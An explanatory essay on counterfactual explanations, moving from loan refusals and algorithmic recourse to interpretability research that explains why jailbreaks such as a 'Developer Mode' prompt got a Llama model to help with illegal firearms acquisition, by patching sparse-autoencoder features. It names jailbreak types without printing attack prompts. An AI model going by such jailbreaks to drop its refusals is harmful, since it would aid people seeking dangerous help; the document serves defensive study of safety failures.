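# When a model's safety failure has many equally minimal counterfactual explanations

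## Counterfactual explanations, from refused loans to jailbroken models

A counterfactual explanation explains a model's output by stating a change that would have produced a different one. Much of the research concerns automated decisions about people. For example, a bank that refused a loan would have approved it if the applicant had earned more. More recently, researchers have begun to explain the safety failures of language models in the same way. When a model trained to refuse harmful requests answers one anyway, the explanation names a few changes inside the model that would have made it refuse.

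The difficulty is that there may be several such explanations. Suppose a model answers a harmful request and two analysts look for the reason. Each finds a handful of internal changes that bring the refusal back, but the two sets have no changes in common.

In *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*, Kumar and Ahuja (2026) studied a prompt that had got a Llama chat model to help with acquiring firearms illegally. At layer 11 of the network, they restored refusal with two changes, strengthening an internal signal that responds to harmful requests and weakening one that responds to harmless requests for computer code. At layer 3, they needed five changes, mostly at punctuation marks, and most of these weakened signals tied to harmless text. Kumar and Ahuja treat the second list as a finer-grained view of the same failure. That may be right, but an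 engineer who saw only the first list would have a rather different idea of what went wrong from one who saw only the second.

### The closest input that gets the other answer

The standard example of a counterfactual explanation is a refused loan. In *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) imagine an applicant who is refused a loan on an income of £30,000 but would have got it on £45,000. Their general definition is that a model returned score *p* because certain variables had certain values, and would have returned *p′* if those variables had had other values and everything else had stayed the same. Ideally the explanation changes as little as possible, so that it describes the "closest possible world" in which the score is different.

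Finding that world is an optimisation problem. Take a trained model $f$, the applicant's data $x$ and the desired output $t$, and search for the new input $c$ that solves

$$\min_{c}\ \max_{\lambda}\ \Big[\,d(x,c)+\lambda\,\big(f(c)-t\big)^2\Big]$$

The first term penalises an input's distance from the real applicant, and the second penalises its output's distance from the desired one. The number $\lambda$ sets how heavily the second term counts, and in practice one raises it until the output is close enough to the target. The procedure resembles ordinary training, except that it changes the input and keeps the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, fixed.

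The explanation depends heavily on the choice of distance $d$. Wachter and colleagues suggest adding up the absolute change in each variable, after dividing it by how much that variable typically varies in the data. This measure tends to leave most variables unchanged, which keeps explanations short. They compare it with plain squared distance on a small neural network they trained to predict law students' first-year grades from earlier grades, an entrance exam score and race, using data known to produce a bias against black students. One black student had a grade average of 3.3, an exam score of 28.0 and a prediction well below the mean. Under squared distance, the student would have reached an average prediction with a grade average of 5.3, an exam score of 28.9 and a different race. For the same student and network, the suggested distance leaves the grade average at 3.3, raises the exam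 score to 33.5 and again changes race.

In the same experiment, the short final explanations for the white students never mention race, although the network clearly used it. Wachter and colleagues point out that a counterfactual that changes race is evidence that the decision depended on race, but the absence of such a change is not evidence that race was irrelevant.

They allow that a decision can have more than one explanation. Several changes may lead to the same outcome, and the search itself can reach different answers from different random starting points. They propose offering these answers together as a varied set, which they prefer in many situations to the single closest counterfactual, because the closest change might involve something the applicant cannot alter, while a slightly more distant one involves something the applicant can.

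This form of explanation has since gained some legal standing in Europe. In 2017 Wachter and colleagues argued that EU data protection law contained no binding right to an explanation. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that the law does contain such a right. A mobile operator had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. According to the judgment, a complex formula would not meet the duty to explain, but a national court could accept a statement of how far different personal data would have changed the result.

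### Recourse for the refused applicant

Algorithmic recourse is advice on what a person should change to get a different automated decision. It is easy to confuse with explanation, and usage in the field varies. *A survey of algorithmic recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2020) puts both under the heading of recourse, but separates two questions that a rejected applicant might ask, "Why was I rejected?" and "What can I do?" Answering the first requires knowing only how the model's output depends on its inputs, while answering the second also requires knowledge of the world, because a person who changes one thing usually changes others. For instance, someone who raises their income by switching careers now has a short employment history. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) answers both questions for a homeowner refused a personal loan. The explanation is that an income $10,000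 higher would have secured the loan, and the recommendation is to extend the mortgage from 10 years to 20.

Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, turn the search for advice into a formula much like the one above. For a person with data $x$, find the action $a$ that solves

$$\min\ \text{cost}(a;x)\quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x+a)=+1,\quad a\in A(x)$$

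where $+1$ means approval and $A(x)$ contains only the actions open to that person. Nobody can become younger, so $A(x)$ excludes any change to age.

Their example is a hypothetical applicant with three ways to get credit: going from five credit cards to three, cutting a debt of $3,250 to $1,000, or opening both a savings account and a retirement account. Each option is enough on its own, and no two share a change. Ustun and colleagues call the whole list a "flipset". Here, a *flipping set* is a single entry in that list, meaning a set of changes that together reverse the output. Recourse research has therefore included disjoint explanations since its early days, and they help the applicant, who can choose among three options.

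### Refusals, jailbreaks and what happens inside the model

A language model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts what comes next. With only this training, it would help with harmful requests as readily as with harmless ones, so developers train it further. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic method, which is to fine-tune the model on harmful requests paired with refusals. Another common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the kinds of answer that people prefer. Models trained by either method also refuse harmless requests that merely look harmful. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) traces this side effect to the content of the training responses.

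Refusal can also work differently from one model to another. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) compared three training methods on three models: ordinary fine-tuning, fine-tuning on written reasoning that justifies the safety decision, and a method that trains on preferences between answers. The training method changed how the models computed refusal internally. An explanation that holds for one model may therefore be little help in understanding another, even if both refuse the same requests.

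A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a safety-trained model to answer a harmful request it would otherwise refuse. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) sorts jailbreaks into wrappers, which embed the original request in a template, and rewrites, which rephrase it. Within and beyond these types, some jailbreaks use role-play, translation or encoding, while others append text optimised by an algorithm or spread the request over several turns of conversation.

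To explain why a jailbreak worked, researchers look at the model's *activations*. The model passes its tokens through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers for every token. These numbers are the activations, and the next layer computes its own from them. A *feature* is a direction in the space of activations that researchers interpret as representing one concept, such as "this request is harmful". *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) explains that many researchers moved away from interpreting neurons individually, one number at a time, because a single neuron often seemed to respond to several kinds of thing at once.

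A *sparse autoencoder* is the usual tool for finding features. It is a small network that learns to rewrite activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Given activations $h$, it computes

$$z=\sigma(W_{\text{enc}}h+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat h=W_{\text{dec}}z+b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here $z$ is far longer than $h$ but almost all its entries are zero, $\sigma$ is a non-linear function, and $\hat h$ is the autoencoder's reconstruction of $h$. Each entry of $z$ gives the strength of one feature, and $W_{\text{dec}}$ stores that feature's direction. People or software label the features after training, usually by looking at the texts on which each is most active. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, stress that features can be perfectly interpretable without being unique. Training optimises for a sparse dictionary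 that rebuilds the activations well, and more than one such dictionary may exist.

Finding a feature does not show that it affects the output. For that, researchers intervene:

- *Activation patching* replaces part of the activations on one prompt with those from another. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, use the prompts "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The researcher runs the model on the first and saves its activations, then runs it on the second while overwriting chosen activations with the saved ones, and checks whether the answer moves from Rome towards Paris.
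- *Ablation* sets activations to zero or to an average value. *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* (2025) does this to groups of sparse-autoencoder features to test their part in refusal.
- *Steering* adds a direction, the steering vector, to the activations, often at every token. The strength needs care: too little has no effect, and too much produces nonsense.

For a jailbreak, the researcher saves activations from the plain harmful request, which the model refuses, and patches them into the run on the jailbreak prompt. Kumar and Ahuja's method, LOCA, does this one feature and one token at a time until the refusal returns, which takes about six patches on average in a Llama model. Success shows that the patches were *sufficient* to restore refusal. Heimersheim and Nanda test whether patches are necessary by patching in the opposite direction, and they warn that neither sufficiency nor necessity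 implies the other.

### How far the loan resembles the jailbreak

Joshi and colleagues ask about jailbreaks in much the same form as Wachter and colleagues: for a specific prompt on which the jailbreak succeeded, what change in the activations *would have* caused refusal? The parts of the two questions correspond as follows.

| | Refused loan | Jailbroken model |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | The applicant's attributes, such as income or debt | Features in the model's activations |
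| Desired output | Approval | Refusal |
| Cost of a change | Money, time and effort for the applicant | Number of patched features |
| Changes to avoid | Those no applicant could make | Those that push activations outside their normal range |

The last row matters more than it might seem. Wachter and colleagues note that an algorithm can change an image classifier's answer with alterations too small for people to see, apparently because the altered image no longer quite resembles any real image. They conclude that a counterfactual has to come from a *possible* world as well as a close one. Kumar and Ahuja have a similar worry about steering, and choose patching partly because it uses activations the model really produced.

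Loan refusals and jailbreaks differ in what people want the explanation for. A loan applicant wants one workable route to approval and does not much care whether it reveals anything about the bank's model. Ustun and colleagues state explicitly that the actions they compute do not reflect the principal reasons for a prediction. An engineer or auditor investigating a jailbreak wants those reasons. Having several routes gives the applicant a choice, but if three separate sets of changes each restore refusal, the engineer or auditor has three competing diagnoses.

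The reason for preferring a smaller change also differs between loans and models. A loan applicant has to carry out every extra step, so the route that takes the least effort really is better. Patching an extra feature places no comparable burden on anyone. Kumar and Ahuja want few patches because they hope to isolate the most important ones, and because people can only take in a few items at a time. The second reason supports writing short explanations, but it concerns readers and is not evidence that the model relied on the features in the shortest list.

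The features on the list are also less reliable than an item like income, which means the same thing whichever model the bank uses. A feature depends on the autoencoder that produced it, and its label is an interpretation that can be wrong. In the firearms case, the last of the five patches at layer 3 brought the refusal back, even though it *strengthened* a feature that responds mostly to harmless questions. Kumar and Ahuja think they probably misread the feature.

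### Three things people might do with the explanation

Wachter and colleagues wanted counterfactuals to help people understand a decision, contest it, and change the next one. Each aim has a rough counterpart for a jailbroken model, and each requires something different from the explanation.

Repairing a jailbroken model is the counterpart of changing the next loan decision. An engineer might try to fix the features in a flipping set, either by retraining the model around them or by adjusting them whenever the model runs. Kumar and Ahuja suggest that local explanations like theirs could form the basis of such defences. A repair can succeed without a unique explanation, provided it also works on prompts the engineer has not seen. But according to Joshi and colleagues, a restored refusal establishes something only about the single run in which it occurred.

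Contesting a decision corresponds to auditing a model, where an outsider relies on the explanation as evidence of why a safety failure occurred. It matters here who picked the explanation, because a developer with several equally short ones could hand over the least embarrassing without saying anything false.

The most demanding use of a counterfactual explanation is to support a claim about what the model represents. Kumar and Ahuja make such a claim about a jailbreak that told the model it was in a privileged "Developer Mode". They interpret the two patches at layer 11 as showing that the jailbreak led the model to represent the request as similar to a harmless question about code. This interpretation rests on one flipping set, at one layer, with labels from one dictionary. If an equally good set at the same layer had nothing to do with code, it would be hard to know how to interpret their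 claim.

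## What minimal means, and why a minimal explanation need not be unique

Kumar and Ahuja call their jailbreak explanations minimal, which makes it easy to assume that each jailbreak has exactly one. But "minimal" has several meanings, and none of them guarantees a single answer. Take an invented example. A jailbroken model refuses again once patches have pushed it at least 3 points towards refusal, and an analyst has five patches to choose from, each to a different feature:

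| Patch | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points towards refusal | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Adding up the points is an idealisation, because real patches can reinforce or cancel one another. Of the 31 ways to apply at least one patch, 27 restore refusal. Only four of those 27 contain no unnecessary patches: {A}, {B}, {C, D} and {C, E}. {A} and {B} tie for smallest, and no patch belongs to all four.

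An analyst who reports {A} or {B} can correctly say that no shorter explanation exists. An analyst who reports {C, D} can't say this, but can correctly say that the model no longer refuses if either patch is removed.

### Four grades of minimality

Researchers who study circuits, the parts of a network that produce a given behaviour, generally prefer small ones because they are easier to interpret. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish four senses in which a circuit can be minimal. They first test whether the circuit is *faithful*, meaning that it behaves as the whole network does, and then ask which components they can remove without making it fail the test.

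Their definitions concern circuits that preserve a behaviour, but they carry over to changes that flip one. Instead of removing components and checking that the behaviour survives, the analyst undoes patches and checks that the refusal survives:

- A flipping set is *quasi-minimal* if it contains at least one patch whose loss would undo the flip. {A, D} qualifies because of A, even though D contributes nothing.
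- It is *locally minimal* if undoing any single patch loses the flip.
- It is *subset-minimal* if undoing any patch or group of patches loses the flip.
- It is *cardinally minimal*, or simply smallest, if no other flipping set has fewer members.

Each grade implies the ones above it. The set {A, B} fails all four, because removing either patch does not affect the refusal.

In the five-patch example, every locally minimal set is also subset-minimal. That isn't true in general, and Hadad and colleagues demonstrate the gap with a toy circuit built on XOR. This operation, written $\oplus$, outputs 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1, so two equal inputs cancel out. The network has two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each either 0 or 1, and six components:

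$$v_1=x_2,\quad v_2=v_3=x_1,\quad v_4=v_5=x_1\oplus x_2,\quad v_6=0$$

The XOR of all six is $x_2$, and a circuit counts as faithful if it also outputs $x_2$ for every input. The circuit $\{v_1,v_2,v_3\}$ is faithful because the two copies of $x_1$ cancel out and leave $x_2$. It stops being faithful if it loses any one of the three, since the output is always 0 without $v_1$ and $x_1\oplus x_2$ without either $v_2$ or $v_3$. But removing $v_2$ and $v_3$ together keeps the circuit faithful, because $v_1$ alone outputs $x_2$. An analyst who tested the components one at a time would conclude that all three matter, even though $v_2$ and $v_3$ only cancel each other.

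The pair $\{v_2,v_4\}$ is subset-minimal because it outputs $x_2$ and neither member does so alone, but the smallest circuit is $\{v_1\}$. Hadad and colleagues give $\{v_1,\dots,v_5\}$ as an example of quasi-minimality, although that set is also locally minimal. A clearer example is $\{v_1,v_6\}$, where $v_6$ is useless.

This network has only one smallest circuit, $\{v_1\}$. It also has four other subset-minimal circuits, each pairing $v_2$ or $v_3$ with $v_4$ or $v_5$, and none of them includes $v_1$. So a unique smallest explanation can coexist with others that have no unnecessary components and describe an entirely different mechanism.

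### What has to stay unpatched

One can also ask which features are enough, if held at their current values, to keep the jailbreak working. In the five-patch example, holding A, B and C fixed is enough, because D and E supply only 2 points between them. Holding A, B, D and E fixed is also enough, because C supplies only 2. The only minimal sets are {A, B, C} and {A, B, D, E}.

Each list determines the other. To protect the jailbreak, a set has to contain at least one member of every flipping set, since otherwise someone could still apply a whole flipping set. A set that does this is a *hitting set*. Hitting {A}, {B}, {C, D} and {C, E} requires A and B, plus either C or both D and E, which gives the two protecting sets, {A, B, C} and {A, B, D, E}. Conversely, the minimal ways to hit both protecting sets are A alone, B alone, C with D, and C with E, which are the four flipping sets.

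The idea comes from work on faulty machines. Reiter (1987), in *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles*, defined a diagnosis as a minimal set of components whose failure would account for what an engineer observes. He defined a conflict set as a group of components that cannot all be working, given the observations, and proved that the diagnoses are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the conflict sets. One of his examples has the same structure as the five patches. Three multipliers each compute 3 × 2. One adder sums the results of the first and second multipliers, and another adder sums those of the second and third. Both adders should output 12, but the first outputs 10. There are four diagnoses:

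- the first multiplier is faulty;
- the first adder is faulty;
- the second and third multipliers are both faulty, with errors that cancel at the second adder;
- the second multiplier and the second adder are both faulty.

Reiter took the four diagnoses as a sign that the engineer needed more information. If a probe on the first multiplier read 6, the correct value, it would eliminate the first diagnosis and leave the other three. (Measurements don't always shorten the list. If the second multiplier's output turned out to be 5, all four diagnoses would be replaced by four new ones with three faults each.) Flipping sets are different because {A} and {C, D} each do in fact restore the model's refusal, so no further measurement of the same run could rule either of them out.

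Reiter also had a reason to favour short diagnoses. Components normally fail independently, so one fault is more likely than two at once. This argument doesn't transfer to patches, because the analyst applies them, so they have no probability of occurring.

In *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020) extended Reiter's result to machine learning. An *abductive* explanation of a prediction is a minimal set of input values that guarantees it, whatever the other inputs are. A *contrastive* explanation is a minimal set of inputs that one could change to get a different prediction. Ignatiev and colleagues proved that the explanations of each kind are the minimal hitting sets of the explanations of the other kind. Flipping sets correspond to contrastive explanations, and the sets that protect the jailbreak correspond to abductive ones.

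They illustrate this with a decision tree that predicts whether a user will read or skip an item. It predicts "skip" for anything long and "read" for anything short that starts a new thread. For a short follow-up, it predicts "read" only if the user knows the author. For a short item in a new thread by a known author, Ignatiev and colleagues give "short and new" as the only abductive explanation for "read". But "short and by a known author" also guarantees that prediction, since the tree then predicts "read" whether or not the thread is new. An equally good explanation is thus easy to overlook, even in a small tree with four inputs. Applying the duality would have revealed the omission. The prediction flips if one changes the length, or both the thread and the author, and the minimal hitting sets of those two options are length with thread and length with author.

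The duality also lets researchers compute whichever list is easier and derive the other from it. For decision trees, *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (2021) gives an efficient way to list every contrastive explanation, but no such guarantee holds for the abductive ones. Finding the smallest hitting set is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case, though *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023) notes that modern solvers can often manage it. The lists can also differ greatly in length. If twelve features form six pairs, and patching both members of any pair restores refusal, there are 6 subset-minimal flipping sets. But protecting the jailbreak requires leaving a member of every pair alone, and there are $2^6=64$ minimal ways to do that.

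### How quickly the number grows

Suppose instead that the twelve features are interchangeable and that patching any six of them restores refusal. Every group of six is then a smallest flipping set, and the number of groups is

$$\binom{12}{6}=\frac{12!}{6!\,6!}=924$$

If two analysts each picked one of these sets at random, their sets would have three features in common on average. Each set also has a counterpart that shares none of its features, made up of the six left over.

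The features don't need to be equal for this to happen. If refusal takes 6 points and each patch supplies between 1 and 1.15, any six of the twelve patches are enough but no five are, so there are still 924 smallest sets. If refusal takes any ten of twenty features, there are 184,756 smallest sets, and if it takes any fifteen of thirty, there are about 155 million.

These figures are upper bounds. No subset-minimal set can contain another, so by Emanuel Sperner's 1928 theorem, twelve features can yield at most 924 such sets. A model that needed all twelve patches would have just one. Researchers have to test where real models fall between these extremes, and they can test every combination only for small groups of candidates, since twelve patches have 4,095 non-empty combinations and thirty have more than a billion.

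### What a greedy search returns

Since checking every combination soon becomes impossible, most methods add to or remove from a single set. The standard procedure that Hadad and colleagues describe starts with the full network and goes through its components in a given order, removing each one that the circuit does not need. The equivalent for a jailbreak is to apply every patch and then try to undo them one by one.

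If the search tries the five patches in the order A, B, C, D, E, it undoes A, which leaves 7 points, and then B, which leaves 4. It has to keep C, because D and E alone would give only 2. It then undoes D, keeps E, and returns {C, E}. In the reverse order, it undoes E, D, C and B, and returns {A}. Of the 120 possible orders, 46 lead to {A}, 46 to {B}, 14 to {C, D} and 14 to {C, E}, all for the same model.

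Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that the order influences the circuit. They fix the order in their experiments, working from later layers to earlier ones and following a set sequence within each layer. This makes the result repeatable, but another team using a different order could consistently get a different circuit.

Hadad and colleagues prove that a single pass of the search always ends in a subset-minimal set if the test is *monotonic*. For circuits, this means that adding components never makes a faithful circuit unfaithful. For patches, it means that once a set restores refusal, adding more patches never undoes it. Suppose the search returned a set $S$ although a smaller set $T$ inside $S$ was enough to restore refusal. Pick a patch $c$ in $S$ but not in $T$. When the search tried undoing $c$, all of $T$ was still in place, so by monotonicity the refusal would have survived and the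 search would have dropped $c$. This contradicts $c$ being in $S$.

So monotonicity ensures that the set has no unnecessary members, but it doesn't determine which such set the search returns. Under monotonicity, an analyst can get any subset-minimal set by putting its members last in the order.

Without monotonicity, the search is no longer even guaranteed to remove unnecessary terms. Hadad and colleagues give a network that outputs $\text{ReLU}(x)-\text{ReLU}(x)+x$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The first two terms cancel, so the last term alone would be enough. But for positive inputs, removing any one term changes the output, so the search stops immediately and returns the whole network. The search would keep any number of added cancelling pairs for the same reason.

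The same problem arises in diagnosis. *Characterizing Diagnoses and Systems* (de Kleer, Mackworth and Reiter, 1990) considers two inverters in a row, each of which should turn 0 into 1 and 1 into 0. The input is 0, and the final output is 1 when it should be 0. Suppose a broken inverter can only output 0 or pass its input through unchanged. Then a fault in either inverter alone explains the output, but adding a fault in the other makes the explanation fail, because a broken first inverter would send 0 to the second, and a broken second inverter could not turn that into 1.

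Patches to a language model could interfere with one another in a similar way. Contrastive explanations, as Ignatiev and colleagues define them, avoid this problem because an input in the set may take *any* value, including its old one, so enlarging the set only adds options. But a patch imposes one specific value. If patches interfere, the hitting-set duality can also fail, and Hadad and colleagues assume monotonicity when they prove their version of the duality for circuits.

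They also give a condition that guarantees it. Roughly, the circuit has to match the network for every input in a continuous region, and for every combination of values that such inputs could produce in the excluded components. For an image classifier with 72 components, certifying even the part about inputs took about 50 minutes per circuit on average, while ordinary spot checks took a fraction of a second. A jailbreak explanation usually involves one prompt and one set of replacement activations in a much larger model, so the analyst can't assume that the condition holds.

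Where monotonicity does hold, the duality can show how close a greedy result is to the smallest possible circuit. On a digit classifier with 31 neurons, Hadad and colleagues listed the groups of up to three neurons whose removal broke the behaviour, then computed the smallest set containing at least one neuron from each group. No faithful circuit can be smaller than that set. In some runs the greedy circuit was the same size, so it was a smallest circuit, though not necessarily the only one.

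### Breaking ties with a distance measure

A natural response to ties is to measure the size of the changes instead of counting patches. Suppose that patches A to E change their features by 4, 5, 1, 1 and 2 units, and that those features typically vary by 2, 5, 0.25, 0.5 and 1 units. An analyst might add up the raw changes, or first divide each one by its feature's typical variation, much as Wachter and colleagues did with the law students' data.

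| Flipping set | Number of patches | Total change | Total change relative to typical variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| {A} | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| {B} | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| {C, D} | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| {C, E} | 2 | 3 | 6 |

Counting patches leaves {A} and {B} tied. The two finer measures each give a unique answer, but the answers differ. The total change is smallest for {C, D}, and the relative change is smallest for {B}.

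For *any* subset-minimal flipping set, some distance measure makes it the unique minimum. For example, {C, E} is the unique minimum if C and E each have a weight of 0.01 and every other patch has a weight of 1. The set then has a total weight of 0.02, while any other flipping set has to include at least one of the other patches and so has a total weight of at least 1. The same method works for the other three sets. Using a distance measure to select an explanation therefore doesn't show that the explanation is the right one. It moves the choice from the explanations to the measure, where it may be harder to notice.

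That is acceptable if there is an independent reason for the measure, such as the time and money an applicant must spend on recourse. For patches, one could argue for staying close to activations that the model normally produces, but there are several ways to define "close", and they can lead to different sets.

### Summaries that are unique

An analyst can avoid choosing one subset-minimal set by reporting something that depends on all of them. There are a few ways to do this, and each discards some information.

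The *intersection* contains the features that appear in every subset-minimal flipping set. Any such feature is important, because no combination of the available patches restores refusal without it. But the intersection is empty if any two of the sets share no features. It is empty for both the five patches and the twelve interchangeable features, so it can't distinguish these cases.

The *union* contains every feature that appears in at least one of the sets. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) proves that a feature belongs to some abductive explanation exactly when it belongs to some contrastive one, so the union is the same for both kinds. The union also leaves out features that never change the outcome. A sixth patch worth half a point would push the model towards refusal, but it would never be the patch that determined whether it refused, so it wouldn't appear. However,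 the union doesn't show how the features combine. For the five patches it is {A, B, C, D, E}, and a reader couldn't tell from this that A is enough alone, or that D and E together are not enough.

*Degree of responsibility* retains more by giving each feature a score. It grew out of a problem with the ordinary test for causes, which lawyers call the but-for test. Under this test, one event causes another if the second would not have happened without the first. The test fails when an outcome is *overdetermined*, meaning that more than enough was present to cause it. In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern give the example of a candidate who wins an election 11–0. No single vote passes the test, since the candidate would have won without it, yet it would be odd to conclude that no vote was a cause.

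Their solution is to count how many other things would have to change before the outcome depended on the one in question. If the smallest such number is $k$, the degree of responsibility is

$$\frac{1}{k+1}$$

and anything that isn't a cause at all scores 0. In the 11–0 election, five others would have to switch sides before a given vote became decisive, so each voter scores 1/6. In a 6–5 election, each vote for the winner is already decisive and scores 1.

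Changing either A or B alone would have prevented the model from complying with the jailbreak, so both features score 1. C becomes decisive only after one other change, such as patching D, so it scores 1/2. D and E also score 1/2, because each becomes decisive once C is patched. As long as patches are monotonic, a feature's score is 1 divided by the size of the smallest subset-minimal flipping set that contains it.

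Unlike the intersection and the union, these scores single out A and B. But they give C, D and E the same score of 1/2, even though C can work with either D or E, while D and E can't work with each other. If an engineer patched D and E because of their scores, the jailbreak would still work. The scores also don't determine the flipping sets. If C, D and E were each worth 1.5 points, any two of them would restore refusal, but all five scores would stay the same.

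The scores also depend on the outcome the analyst asks about. If the analyst patches both A and B and then asks why the model *refused*, the refusal is overdetermined, and each patch scores only 1/2. Legal theorists have an alternative for such cases, the NESS test, which counts something as a cause if it is a necessary element of a sufficient set. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) compares this test with the structural approach. For the five patches, the test reduces to whether a patch is in the union, so it counts all five as causes without ranking them.

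Finally, a score is unique only for a fixed list of variables. In another example from Chockler and Halpern, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock gets there first. If the causal model includes only who threw, each throw scores 1/2. If it also includes whose rock hit the bottle, Suzy's throw scores 1 and Billy's 0. For a jailbroken language model, the variables are usually the features of a particular sparse autoencoder, and using a different autoencoder could change the responsibility scores for the same jailbreak.

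## How widely counterfactual explanations of one decision differ

The four flipping sets for the five patches came from an invented example. To see how much explanations differ in practice, researchers can run several explanation algorithms on the same trained model and the same person's data. The results often differ, which is called the *disagreement problem*. The name is slightly misleading because the explanations can all be true, just as each of the three routes to credit in Ustun and colleagues' example would work.

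Changing the model can also change the explanation. But even with one fixed model, explanations can differ because several are equally minimal, because algorithms use different criteria, or because the search involves chance.

### Ties, criteria and chance

Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026), in *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, studied 3,755 predictions made on 21 public datasets by tree ensembles, which add up the scores of many small decision trees. For each prediction, they tried to list every way of flipping it that changes as few attributes as possible. They finished 3,327 lists within five minutes each, and these contained between 1 and 17,697 tied counterfactuals, with a median of 19. The 428 unfinished lists probably include many of the longest, because listing the ties takes up most of the running time.

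The median of 19 can include several explanations that change the same attributes. A tree ensemble treats all values between two thresholds alike, and each such range counts separately, so two higher income bands for the same person would count as two explanations. Ties can also involve different attributes, as {A} and {B} did for the five patches.

Explanations can tie under a single criterion, and algorithms also differ in the criteria they use. Most aim for some mix of *sparsity* (changing few attributes), *proximity* (a small total change) and *plausibility* (a result that resembles real data). These goals can conflict. For example, telling a loan applicant to wait 200 years changes only one attribute, but it isn't plausible.

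Most algorithms can't check every possibility, so they rely partly on chance. *Flexible and Robust Counterfactual Explanations with Minimal Satisfiable Perturbations* (2023) lists random starting points, random samples and random selection among candidates as reasons why one algorithm can return different explanations on different runs. The search usually has many local minima, which are solutions that no small adjustment improves, and the starting point affects which one it reaches. Settings such as the step size and the stopping rule also affect the result. *Achieving Diversity in Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) notes that some researchers use this randomness deliberately to get a varied set of explanations. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) treats variation within one method and variation between methods as parts of the same problem.

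### Ten explanations of one woman's income

Brughmans, Melis and Martens (2024), in *Disagreement amongst counterfactual explanations*, compared ten counterfactual algorithms. They illustrate the problem with a record from the Adult dataset, which researchers use to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The record describes a 26-year-old widowed Native American woman from France, with little schooling, who works 40 hours a week in a craft and repair job for local government. The model predicts that she earns less than $50,000. The algorithms, four of which are versions of one called NICE, returned these ways to flip the prediction:

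| Algorithm | Attributes changed | Number |
|---|---|---|
| NICE(prox) and NICE(spars) | Capital gain, from $0 to $8,614 | 1 |
| DiCE | Capital gain to $28,533; age to 50 | 2 |
| GeCo | Race, marital status, country, survey weight; age to 17 | 5 |
| NICE(none) and NICE(plaus) | Capital gain to $8,614; race, country, hours, survey weight; age to 43 | 6 |
| SEDC | Sex, marital status, relationship, two measures of education; age to 39 | 6 |
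| WIT | Race, marital status, relationship, occupation, country, survey weight; age to 29 | 7 |
| CFproto | Sex, type of employer, relationship, occupation, two measures of education, hours, country, survey weight; age to 44 | 10 |
| CBR | None found | – |

Two of the algorithms change her sex, four change her race, and three change neither. A company could therefore choose an explanation that makes its model look fair or unfair. Some of the explanations are also strange. SEDC's counterfactual is a man who has never married and whose relationship is "wife", while GeCo changes her age to 17 to move her predicted income above $50,000.

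The table also complicates an argument by Wachter and colleagues, who treated a counterfactual that changes race as evidence that the decision depended on race. That follows only if the change of race is needed to flip the decision. NICE(none) changes race along with five other attributes, but the same rise in capital gain is enough on its own, so the change of race may contribute nothing.

People who use these tools have little to guide their choice. Brughmans and colleagues cite interviews by Krishna and colleagues (2022) about methods that score the importance of each attribute, a different kind of explanation with a similar problem. Of the practitioners interviewed, 84% encountered disagreements between these methods in their daily work, and they tended to use whichever method they knew best.

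### Forty datasets and 192,000 explanations

The full experiment covered 40 datasets, each with 5 to 168 attributes and two possible outcomes. For each dataset, Brughmans and colleagues trained a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees) and a neural network, and explained each model's predictions for 200 cases. Besides the ten counterfactual algorithms, they used SHAP, which scores how much each attribute contributes to a prediction, and Anchors, which looks for an if-then rule that almost guarantees the prediction. They counted the seven highest-scoring attributes as the SHAP explanation. This gave 40 × 2 × 200 × 12 = 192,000 explanations.

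They wanted to know how easily someone with access to all these methods could keep a chosen attribute out of an explanation, or get one in. Let $F$ be the set of all attributes and $E_i$ the set that appears in method $i$'s explanation. They define

$$\text{relative feature exclusion}=\frac{\big|\bigcup_i (F\setminus E_i)\big|}{|F|},\qquad \text{relative feature span}=\frac{\big|\bigcup_i E_i\big|}{|F|}$$

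where "feature" means an attribute. Exclusion is the share of attributes that at least one explanation leaves out, and span is the share that at least one explanation includes. For the woman above, CFproto changes ten of the 14 attributes and WIT changes seven, with five in common. Together they change 12, so the span of these two algorithms is 86%. Nine attributes are missing from at least one of the two explanations, so the exclusion is 64%. (The paper prints 57.1%, but its own formula gives 64.3%.)

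Averaged over all the datasets, the results were:

| | Random forest | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusion, ten counterfactual algorithms | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| Exclusion, with SHAP and Anchors | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| Span, ten counterfactual algorithms | 62.1% | 63.3% |
| Span, with SHAP and Anchors | 73.9% | 72.8% |

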